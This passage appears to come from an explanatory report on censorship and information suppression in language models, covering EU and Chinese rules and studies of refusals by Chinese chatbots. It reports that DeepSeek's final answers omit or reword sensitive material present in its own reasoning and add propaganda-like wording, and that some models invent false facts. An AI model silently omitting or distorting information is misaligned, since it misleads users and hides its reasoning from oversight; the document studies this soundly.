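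The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, requires developers who sign it to assess and reduce four systemic risks from the most capable models. One of these risks is harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data and fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests. Both are forms of suppression, but the code leaves the choice to the developer and doesn't name any narrative to remove.

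Therefore, none of these documents requires a developer to make a model forget a political story. OpenAI and Anthropic ask for something close to contextualisation when a user raises one, and European law allows either approach.

### When a state orders the omission

China's government requires developers to suppress some chatbot answers. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, developers must test a chatbot on at least 500 questions that it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also test it on at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. A chatbot therefore can't pass by refusing every question about China.

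In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. The answer alone doesn't show whether the developer intended this error or the model lacked information and made something up, much as Gemma did about Taiwan after unlearning.

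Censored training data could explain part of the difference, because a model can't reproduce information it wasn't trained on. But the Chinese models also refused more often in English, where uncensored sources are plentiful, which suggests that developers intervened as well.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for omissions that, unlike refusals, a user would miss. They gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. The answers often omitted or reworded sensitive material that had appeared in the reasoning. The omissions included references to government accountability, transparency and civic mobilisation. Some answers also added language that matched state propaganda, so a government can misuse explanation as well as omission.

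The comparison was possible only because DeepSeek shows its reasoning. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, which allowed the search company Perplexity to retrain the R1 model on about 300 censored topics. In February 2025 Perplexity released a version that discusses those topics. Users of a closed model can't repair it this way, and if its reasoning is also hidden, they may never learn what it left out.
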